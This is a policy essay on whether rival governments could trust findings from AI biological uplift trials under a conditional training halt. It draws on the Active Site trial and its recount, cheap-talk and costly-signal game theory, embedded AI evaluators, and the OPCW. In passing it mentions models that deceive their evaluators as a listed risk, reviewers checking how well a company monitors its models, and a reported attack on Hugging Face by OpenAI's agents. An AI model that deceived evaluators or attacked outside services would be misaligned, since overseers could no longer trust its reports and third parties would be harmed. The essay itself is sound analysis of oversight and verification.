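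Other results suggested a small benefit. The model group did better on four of the five tasks and got further through most of the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned. They concluded that the benefit was probably modest and unlikely to exceed a factor of 2.6.

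Whether the model group did significantly better than the internet group at growing cells depends on which participants are counted. Among everyone in the trial, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference is significant. A sponsor that published only a one-line summary could choose whichever result suited it. Hong and colleagues published both, along with an analysis plan they had registered before they knew who was in which group.

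The researchers also disclosed changes to their original plan. After the trial ended, but before they knew which group each person was in, they lowered the pass mark for one of the core tasks because the plan had demanded more than the supplies allowed. They also replaced their main statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. Both changes look reasonable, and a reader can compare them with the original plan. In a sealed trial, a rival would see the final success rates but would not learn that the pass mark had changed.

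An outsider can check how the team formed the groups. An independent statistician assigned people using public random numbers from a US government service. The team had registered in advance when the numbers would be drawn, so tampering would show. The analysis code is also public. None of this would help an attacker much, and a sponsor state could publish the equivalent for most trials.

### What the notebooks revealed

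The participants' notebooks later changed how the result looks. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues) reported a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, a US policy research institute. The reanalysis covered the model group's work on assembling DNA, the only one of the five tasks on which the internet group had finished ahead.

Participants had to choose the right materials from a stock and then do the work by hand. Sixty of the 77 people in the model group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded. By that count, 44 people had the right materials but failed at the lab work, which suggests that the main obstacle was manual skill.

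Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many of the 56 had ordered several items, including the right ones, so they checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in the last attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 had used a combination that could not work, and four more had used the right materials with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41% instead of 21%.

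If all 60 participants had started with a workable combination, as 29 did, and had succeeded at the same rate as those 29, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That is an upper limit because the 29 may have been the most capable participants, and Rodriguez and colleagues say nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway. Manual skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 failed with workable materials.

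They then read the participants' exchanges with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Hong and colleagues had already noted from the transcripts that the models often recommended the wrong materials for this task, but their count did not show how many people went on to use them.

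The mistake arose before the analysis, when someone turned each list of ordered materials into a yes or a no. The data recorded a correct choice for anyone whose order included the right items, so an outsider who reran the analysis would have got 56 every time without finding the mistake. The figure was reproducible by Kelly and colleagues' definition. Only the notebooks recorded what people had used, and only the transcripts could show whether someone who chose wrongly had followed bad advice or ignored good advice.

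The recount does not turn any failure into a success, so the headline result of four against five stands. But it affects how long a rival should rely on that result. If novices failed because they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not help them much, and the finding could stay reassuring for years. If many failed because the model gave them bad advice, the finding may stop being reassuring as soon as a developer releases a model that gives good advice. A sponsor that wanted to keep training would have benefited from the original count without doing anything dishonest.

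The reanalysis does not show that a 2026 model would give novices substantial uplift, because beginners can fail to follow correct advice. Only another trial with people could show whether it would.

### Were the harmless tasks what made this possible?

Defenders of secrecy can reply that Active Site could be open because its tasks were harmless. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody could combine them into something dangerous. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and approved publication. A trial closer to a real weapon would not have got that approval so easily.

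But any laboratory trial with volunteers has to use harmless tasks, so this condition is not unusual. The reply is much stronger for planning trials such as Anthropic's, because the transcripts contain a plan for a biological attack. Yet many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed strongly doubted that paper exercises show what people could do in reality. The trials with the most dangerous records may therefore also be the least convincing. States negotiating a conditional halt could agree in advance to rely on laboratory trials with harmless tasks, and have a board review the tasks before the trials start.

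Trials that use harmless tasks would lose some realism. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain their own materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not show whether a novice could do all of that. A state that disliked a finding could object that the harmless version was too easy or too different from the real task.

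The reply is stronger when the result is alarming. Active Site's transcripts mostly show outdated models helping people a little and sometimes misleading them. If a current model had doubled the success rate, the transcripts would contain advice that got beginners past the hardest steps, and some of that advice would probably also apply to dangerous work. The trial produced no such result, so we cannot learn from it whether the board would have approved publishing one.

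Active Site was also only partly open. Hong and colleagues list the registered plan, the analysis plan and the code as publicly available, but not the transcripts or notebooks. The people who found the mistake also had connections to the trial. Hong and colleagues thank Nelly Mak for comments on their manuscript, and Jon Sanders, the fourth author of the reanalysis, for help with the study. This is good evidence for letting qualified outsiders see the whole record, though they would not normally include a rival government. It is much weaker evidence for publishing all of it.

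Even with that access, the correction came more than eight months after the paper. The trial ended in August 2025, the paper appeared in February 2026 and the recount followed in November. Parties to a conditional halt would have only weeks, so someone outside the research team would need to compare the notebooks with the data before the sponsor announced its finding.

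## When a state can believe a claim it cannot check

If a sponsor announces that its model has crossed the threshold and publishes nothing else, a rival can doubt the announcement without thinking the sponsor dishonest, because the sponsor would benefit from being believed. Economists and political scientists have studied this situation for more than forty years, mostly in other settings.

### Cheap talk

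Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, and the receiver acts on that.

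For example, suppose the danger of a new model is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the rival can cut its training by any amount between 0 and 1. The rival wants the cut to equal the danger, but the sponsor wants it to be 0.1 larger because it benefits from a slower rival. If the rival took exact figures at face value, a sponsor that measured 0.4 would report 0.5. The rival would learn to subtract 0.1 from every report, the sponsor would start reporting 0.6, and the rival could soon learn nothing from exact figures.

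The rival can still believe a cruder report. Suppose the sponsor reports "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. The rival cuts by the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A sponsor that measured exactly 0.3 would like a cut of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the words. Below 0.3 a sponsor does better with "low", and above 0.3 with "high", so it has no reason to lie. If the sponsor wanted a cut 0.25 or more above the right amount, the rival could not rely on even these two words and would do best to ignore any report.

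A threshold finding is a crude report of this kind, so a rival might reasonably believe a sponsor that reports "crossed" even if it would disregard the same sponsor's claim of an uplift ratio of exactly 2.3. But the parties cannot set the threshold anywhere they like. If they set it at 0.6 in this example, the rival would cut by 0.3 after a report of "low" and by 0.8 after a report of "high". A sponsor that measured 0.5 wants a cut of 0.6, which is closer to 0.8 than to 0.3, so it would falsely report "high".

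How much talk can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants can reveal everything, but talk is useless if one side's gain is always the other's loss. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and talk would be useless for a government that took this literally. But an epidemic would hurt both the United States and China, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing named biological risks among the dangers they share, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). The real relationship is somewhere between the two extremes, so crude reports can carry some information.

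*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, applies similar reasoning to states. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a bargain that both prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because each knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and each has an incentive to misrepresent them to get better terms. Even an honest state may not be believed, since a bluffing state would make the same claims. A state could prove its strength by explaining how it would win, but the enemy could then prepare for that plan. The sponsor of a trial with alarming results has a similar problem, because the tasks and transcripts that would convince a rival are also the most useful to an attacker.

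### What a report does to a rival's belief

The rival has to ask how often the sponsor would make the same announcement if it were untrue. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the answer into a number:

chance of a crossing, given the report = true reports ÷ (true reports + false reports)

If a rival puts the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at 20% before any announcement, it expects 200 of 1,000 such models to have crossed. If sponsors report 95% of true crossings, they announce 190 of these. If they also falsely report a crossing for 5% of the 800 models that have not crossed, they make 40 false announcements. An announcement is then true in 190 of 230 cases, so the rival's belief in a crossing rises to about 83%. With a false-report rate of 50%, there are 400 false announcements, so only 190 of 590 are true and the rival's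 belief rises to about 32%.

A report of "not crossed" works similarly, except that the dangerous error is a crossing the sponsor misses or hides. In both "not crossed" rows below, sponsors correctly report "not crossed" for 95% of the models that have not crossed.

| Report | Error rate | Correct reports | Wrong reports | Rival's belief that the model has crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Crossed" | 5% of non-crossings reported as crossings | 190 | 40 | about 83% |
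| "Crossed" | 50% of non-crossings reported as crossings | 190 | 400 | about 32% |
| "Not crossed" | 5% of crossings hidden | 760 | 10 | about 1% |
| "Not crossed" | 60% of crossings hidden | 760 | 120 | about 14% |

Whether 32% justifies a halt depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the rival thinks ignoring a real danger is twice as bad as stopping for nothing, it should stop when its belief that the danger is real passes one in three. It would then stop at 83% and narrowly carry on at 32%. A rival that thought ignoring the danger was ten times as bad would stop at about 9%, so it would have stopped before hearing any report, and a "not crossed" report that left its belief at 14% would not persuade it to start again.

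The error rates include honest mistakes as well as lies. A trial like Active Site's would have missed a model that doubled the odds of success about 64% of the time. If a sponsor honestly reported "not crossed" after such a trial, the rival would put the chance of a crossing at about 14%, the same as in the table's last row. A 50% rate of falsely reported crossings is harder to reach by accident. If honest error accounts for 5%, the rival must suspect that the sponsor would invent a crossing almost half the time when its trial had found none.

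The rival's starting opinion also matters. If it began at 5% instead of 20%, it would reach only 50% after the more trustworthy of the two "crossed" reports.

Better reporting of true crossings does little to make an alarm credible. If sponsors reported every true crossing but kept the 50% false-report rate, the rival's belief in an alarm would rise only from 32% to 33%. Halving the false-report rate would raise it to 49%. So any method of making a finding credible, whether a reviewer, shared files, cryptography or a second trial, has to lower the rate of false alarms or the rate of hidden crossings. It also has to lower the rival's estimate of that rate, because a rival that still assumes a 50% false-report rate will give an alarm 32% belief even if the sponsor is honest.

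### Who gains from which claim

A rival that has no record to inspect will estimate the error rates largely from the claimant's motives. It has good historical reasons to suspect an ulterior motive. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), finds that states negotiate limits on weapons for disarmament, stability and advantage, and that policymakers have often pursued several of these at once, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A state can therefore sincerely fear a weapon and still prefer a halt on terms that leave it ahead.

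A leader gains from a halt if its lead is shrinking, so a rival may suspect it of announcing a crossing to freeze that lead. If its lead is growing, a halt would stop it from gaining more ground, so an announcement that triggers one is against its interest. The incentives are reversed for the state behind, which gains by announcing a crossing if it is falling further back and loses if it is catching up.

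If Chinese leaders believe they can catch up, as the former US official McGuire suggested, they will see an American report of a crossing as self-serving. In that case, a Chinese report of one should be unusually convincing in Washington. American officials who think their lead is growing would see their own announcement as a sacrifice and might not understand why Beijing disagreed. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether a report is credible even if they agreed about the trial itself.

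The motive for falsely claiming "not crossed" is simpler, because any state that wants to keep training has it, whether ahead or behind.

People generally find a claim more believable when it hurts the person making it, because that person has little reason to invent it. In September 2026 the Chinese news site Guangming Online carried a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers had warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig 2026) translates the report. Employees who say this about their own industry seem to be speaking against their interest, although a sceptic could say that frightening claims also advertise how powerful the product is.

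Anthropic also raised such dangers with investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, and a company risks more by leaving a danger out than by listing one that never arrives, so prospectuses tend to list many dangers. The threat of lawsuits discourages companies from hiding risks but also leads to more false alarms. An agreement that punished states only for concealing a crossing could have the same effect.

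### Costly signals

A sponsor can also back its claim by making a sacrifice that a liar would find too great. If it claims that a model has crossed the threshold, the natural sacrifice is to pause its own training before the rival does, where the rival can see it.

A bluffer must lose more from the pause than it would gain from the bluff. Suppose the rival's halt is worth three months of progress to a bluffing sponsor. If the sponsor must first stop its own training for four months, the bluff leaves it a month worse off. An honest sponsor also loses four months, but it avoids training models it believes to be dangerous, so the pause may still be worthwhile. A bluffer would lose so little from a two-week pause that the rival could learn almost nothing from it. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied senders who combine statements that carry no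 penalty for lying with others that do. As the penalty shrinks, his model becomes almost identical to one of pure cheap talk.

Relying on a pause has two practical problems. It may take too long to convince the rival, which meanwhile goes on training models that may be just as dangerous. A pause can also be less of a sacrifice than it looks. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, pointed out that a company whose computing costs outrun its funding may postpone or scale back training anyway. Zhao thought financial pressure could push companies in either direction, so it could not by itself explain calls to slow down. But a rival that knew the sponsor's leading company was short of money would be right to discount its pause.

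A sponsor cannot make a report of "not crossed" credible by pausing, because it makes such a report in order to continue. It could instead accept a penalty that applies only if the report proves false, such as losing a trade concession. If hiding a crossing is worth 10 to the sponsor and the chance of exposure is one in five, the penalty must exceed 50 to make hiding unprofitable. Rivals can rarely impose penalties that large on each other. Raising the chance of exposure to one in two would lower the required penalty to 20, so a modest improvement in checking can deter hiding as well as a very severe penalty can.

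### What a rival can infer from silence

The rival would be better off if the sponsor could withhold evidence but could not fake it. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes this as the opposite extreme from cheap talk and traces it to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Their argument implies that a listener can learn nearly everything, because the listener treats silence as bad news.

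Suppose a trial has found an uplift ratio of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and the sponsor wants its model to look safe. It can publish the authentic result or publish nothing. A sponsor with a ratio of 1 will publish, because that is the best possible result. The rival then knows that a silent sponsor has 2, 3 or 4, which average 3. A sponsor with a ratio of 2 will publish too, so that the rival doesn't assume its ratio is higher. That leaves 3 or 4 for a silent sponsor, so a sponsor with 3 also publishes. Only a sponsor with 4 gains nothing by publishing, so the rival can infer from silence that the ratio is 4.

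This chain of inference breaks if there is an accepted reason for secrecy. Suppose that half of all sponsors publish nothing, whatever they find, because their safety rules forbid it. Some silent sponsors then have harmless models, and the rival cannot tell which. Sponsors that are free to choose will still publish ratios of 1 and 2, but those with 3 or 4 can keep quiet without breaking any rule. The average ratio among all the silent sponsors is about 2.8, so a silent sponsor whose model quadruples people's chances looks only slightly worse than the overall average of 2.5.

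Sponsors of uplift trials can cite safety as an excuse of this kind, and for tasks, transcripts and notebooks it is a good one. The parties to a conditional halt could limit the damage by agreeing beforehand on what the excuse covers. If it did not cover the number of participants, the method of allocating them and the anonymised scores, a sponsor that withheld those would have no safety reason to offer. The rival could then treat its silence as bad news again, which for a claim that the model has crossed the threshold would mean that the trial does not support the claim. This works only if the published parts are authentic, because scores that a sponsor can invent are cheap talk.

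### Arms control that reveals too much or too little

A state may also stay silent because disclosure would make it easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and the states go on arming even though a deal would leave both better off.

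Part of their model covers deals without inspections, in which each side relies on its own spies and satellites. A state keeps to such a deal only if it expects to lose at least as much from getting caught as it expects to gain from cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discount for delay, that a secret attempt to build a weapon costs 1, has a 10% chance of working and is worth 60 if it does. The expected gain is 5. The deal gives the state a reward worth 10, which it loses if the weapon works, because the other side then sees it, or if spies notice a failed attempt. If spies notice 20% of failures, the chance of losing the reward is 28% and the expected loss is only 2.8, so the state cheats. The spies would have to notice about 44% of failures to stop it. Inspectors might catch that many when spies could not, but they would also see everything else on the site.

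Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it, not to hide weapons. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Foreign governments had taken Iraq's secrecy as evidence of weapons when Iraq had another reason for it. The parties to a conditional halt could likewise take a sponsor's silence as evidence that its harmless model is dangerous if they did not accept information hazards as a reason for silence.

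Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage. In the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The two sides agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where they judged the danger of revealing too much to be fairly small.

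This is discouraging for a conditional halt, because satellites cannot show how many novices succeeded in a trial. But much of a trial's protocol reveals little of military value, so the conflict between openness and safety may be mild for some parts of the record and severe for others. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors sometimes miss cheating but never see cheating that isn't there, whereas a rival weighing a trial result also has to worry about false alarms.

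The same conflict affects ordinary talks about AI. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argued in July 2026 that safety talks with China would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They meant to persuade Americans, but a Chinese official could read the argument as a reason to send delegates who say very little.

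### How Chinese officials and scholars see American warnings

Chinese institutions do not generally deny that advanced AI is dangerous. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that in September 2026 the minister of state security listed six main risks, including a threat to the country's political regime. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) noted that the article did not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

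Chinese officials have been much colder towards American warnings that come with a request to slow down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to pace their development. On 14 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*.

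Amodei's essay also proposed blocking chip sales to China and preserving the American lead. Zhao told The Indian Express that Beijing would therefore probably weigh the proposal's competitive effects along with its safety benefits. He read Guo's reply as a response to Amodei's framing, not as a position on any particular mechanism for slowing down. In terms of Bayes' rule, Amodei had given Chinese readers a reason to raise their estimate of the false-report rate, whether or not he was right about the danger.

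Some in the Chinese industry also start with a lower estimate of the risk. According to The Korea Times, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the type of risk American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel it, though he acknowledged the need for balance. A government that had never seen its own models do anything alarming would need better evidence than one that had.

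Liu Chong has made the most specific Chinese request for American disclosure. He heads the centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to the Ministry of State Security. In an article published on 28 September, days after Xi's visit to Washington, he argued that outsiders find it hard to judge the risks of most advanced American models because they are closed, and called on American companies to publish more. *Quản lý rủi ro AI* ("Managing AI risks"), on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, relayed these points from the South China Morning Post. Choi's Korean report on the same article, *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, adds Liu's view that a handful of leading companies should not be able to set the direction of AI governance.

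Liu's complaint resembles the one Western specialists make about system cards, and it is fair but incomplete. But an institute linked to China's main civilian intelligence service would gain from American disclosure in other ways, and neither account mentions a matching request to Chinese companies. Those companies may have had little to disclose, since the Future of Life Institute's comparison in July 2025 found no human uplift trials by DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The American side has also asked for openness. Bessent said before the September summit that he wanted the two powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", but War on the Rocks points out that the arrangements that followed include no means of verification.

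Liu wants the two countries to agree first on what their terms mean, including what counts as a dangerous degree of autonomy, when a model's behaviour becomes a security incident and when developers should slow or stop training. Any conditional halt would need an agreed meaning for "stop training". He does not think the countries need to share model parameters or core technology. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has similarly modest hopes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety", 2026). Xiao thinks that talks cannot end the rivalry but can build technical confidence.

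Liu also doubts that a fixed line between safe and unsafe could keep up with the technology, and prefers a response that grows with the risk. This would suit a rival that is only partly convinced, because a belief of 32% might justify slowing one training run while a belief of 83% justified stopping them all. But each extra level of response gives a sponsor another threshold to cross by exaggerating. In the cheap-talk example, a sponsor that wanted the rival to cut by just 0.1 too much could make at most two levels believable.

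## Review by a trusted third party

A rival that doesn't trust the sponsor may still trust someone else. Under one proposal, a reviewer who works for neither government would read the whole trial record, including transcripts and notebooks, and publish only a judgement on it. The judgement might be a single sentence, such as "the record supports the claim that this model doubles a novice's success rate". The reviewer can look for the faults that an open record would expose, while an attacker learns almost nothing. The Active Site recount needed only a few readers, and nobody had to publish the notebooks.

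How much a review helps depends on how far the rival trusts the reviewer. The rival in the earlier example expects half of the models that have not crossed to set off false alarms, so an alarm raises its belief in a crossing only from 20% to 32%. If it is sure that a reviewer would stop four in five of those false alarms, an alarm that passes review raises its belief to 70%. If it thinks there is an even chance that the reviewer would do whatever the sponsor wanted, it expects the reviewer to stop only two in five, and its belief rises to 44%.

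### Reviewers already at work

SecureBio comes closest to filling this role for biology. It tests unreleased models for their developers, recently including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It follows AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. AEF-1 covers access, conflicts of interest, independence of analysis, reporting of methods and the protection of sensitive information.

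In its published principles, SecureBio explains how it applies each part. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and says in its public report if its access was too limited. Some companies cover its costs and others pay nothing, but no payment depends on the result. It shows developers a draft so they can point out confidential business information, which it can then remove. Developers have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the rest, since a gap could mean the model had already seen the answers.

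Most of these practices suit tests that the model itself takes. A reviewer of an uplift trial also has to check what people did over days or weeks. SecureBio did this in the Active Site recount but, judging by its principles, does not do it routinely in pre-release assessments.

METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, has more experience of reviewing companies' confidential information and publishing its conclusions. Anthropic gave it non-public material for its review of the part of a February 2026 risk report about AI speeding up research. METR (2026) concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." For a wider study published that May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had had before, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February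 to March 2026)* (2026). Neither review concerned biology, but the first shows that a reviewer can see confidential evidence, disagree with the company and publish the disagreement.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". At the end of the month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. It commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to force a company to admit an auditor.

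Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes outside evaluation as a way to be publicly accountable without releasing hazardous or commercially sensitive information.

The companies decide the terms, which vary a good deal.

| Reviewer and company | What the reviewer sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
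| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, records of flagged behaviour and staff whom OpenAI chooses, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
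| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | Its findings, once OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Its findings, once OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

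SecureBio's review, the only biological one in the table, is also one of the most restricted. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic and puts SecureBio in the first, where evaluators need approval to publish. This is in tension with SecureBio's own principle of publishing independent reports where disclosure is appropriate. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats the reviewed chapter's disclosures about chemical and biological weapons as the most serious in the report.

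The four reviewers at OpenAI are studying how models behave and how well the company monitors them, so none is checking a biological trial. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the four were good choices but that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no reviewer can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the reviewers (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

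Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before reviewers publish them. This is ordinary practice for software flaws, where early publication helps attackers. Under a conditional halt, though, the delay would let a sponsor keep training without the rival's knowledge after a reviewer had confirmed a crossing.

How to fund reviewers is also unsettled. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy, to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government money would be better. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the company they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a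 plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR receives model access and computing credits from several developers. An article in Tech Policy Press proposed that AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no reviewer depends on the company it reviews.

### Why these reviewers would not convince a rival

METR's presence can partly reassure an American reader who worries that a company is hiding something, because METR does not work for the company and has criticised it in print. A Chinese official worries instead that the company, the reviewer and the US government all want China to slow down. Paying the reviewer from a neutral fund would not change that.

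The reviewers are overwhelmingly American. The listed speakers at the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum came from organizations such as Berkeley, MIT, RAND, METR and SecureBio. SecureBio says it makes every effort to follow export control rules, which could stop it from telling Chinese officials what it had seen. Governments have their own group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but China is not a member of that either. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

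METR's public record also shows its independence mainly in one direction. It criticised Anthropic for claiming too confidently that a risk was very low, which should reassure Beijing if it fears that a company is concealing that its model has crossed a danger threshold. The criticism is less useful if Beijing fears a false alarm, because a safety organisation that challenges comforting claims may be less inclined to challenge frightening ones. METR could address this by publishing a review that found a company's alarm exaggerated, but companies rarely ask anyone to check whether their models are less dangerous than they have claimed.

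Reviewers also depend on the sponsor for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers, and NPR described a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. Whatever its principles, a reviewer that expects to need the same company's cooperation again has a reason to be lenient.

Even a willing company may not give a reviewer enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents spent six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Eight weeks of chat transcripts from 77 novices would pose a similar problem. A Chinese reviewer would hardly trust an American model to read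 the transcripts of an American trial, nor would an American reviewer trust a Chinese model to read those of a Chinese trial, so each would want to use their own side's model or read the transcripts themselves.

The discussion so far assumes an American sponsor. If China reported the finding, Washington would have even less basis for judging it. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Zhao told The Indian Express that current rules give no independent outsider a continuing role inside a Chinese laboratory during development. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 recommends that developers check safety during training and lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk, but it is only guidance.

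### The chemical weapons model

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and already gives rival governments technical judgements on sensitive evidence. Its 193 members include the United States, China and Russia.

When OPCW inspectors send samples off-site, at least two designated laboratories must analyse them. The network of designated laboratories spans about 20 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Singapore and Switzerland. The inspected state can keep part of each sample and test it. The OPCW can also slip in control samples whose contents it knows, to catch a laboratory that makes mistakes or invents results.

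A laboratory earns its designation by repeatedly passing OPCW proficiency tests, in which it must correctly identify the relevant chemicals in samples whose contents the OPCW already knows. It fails a test if it reports a chemical that isn't there. It has to keep taking the tests to keep its designation.

A confidentiality annex governs the information the OPCW collects. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, inspectors may ask only for information they need, and a special commission settles disputes over breaches. The system has not prevented every leak, and Russian military intelligence tried to hack the organisation in 2018. A member state can refuse a named inspector when the OPCW circulates its list, but it can't remove someone from a team once it has notice of an inspection.

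The OPCW used many of these procedures in 2018, after a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. At Britain's request, it collected samples and sent them to designated laboratories. Its public summary confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not name it. The OPCW gave the name and structure in a classified report that every member state could read, including Russia.

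Russia did not accept the finding. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found a different substance. The OPCW replied that the substance came from a control sample it had prepared to check the laboratories' work. No procedure can force a government to accept a finding that hurts it, but Lavrov had to make a specific accusation, which the OPCW could answer.

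#### What a human trial can borrow

Proficiency tests would transfer well to reviewers of these trials. An organiser could write ten imaginary trial records and plant faults in six of them, such as a pass mark that changed halfway or a control group with access to a chatbot. Institutes that wanted to act as reviewers would have to find most of the faults without wrongly rejecting the other four records. Both governments would then have a measured error rate for each institute, Chinese or American. The rate would show how often reviewers make honest mistakes, but not how often they would lie.

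The right to refuse reviewers in advance and most of the confidentiality rules would also transfer. Anthropic's terms for METR suggest that a reviewer can assess risk without seeing a model's architecture, the part a company would least want a competitor to have.

Split samples are central to chemical inspections, but the method does not transfer to trial records. Inspectors collect a chemical sample themselves, so two laboratories can each test half of it without relying on the inspected state. But the sponsor writes the trial record. If the sponsor invented 20 participants, two panels reading the same file would see the same false data and could agree perfectly.

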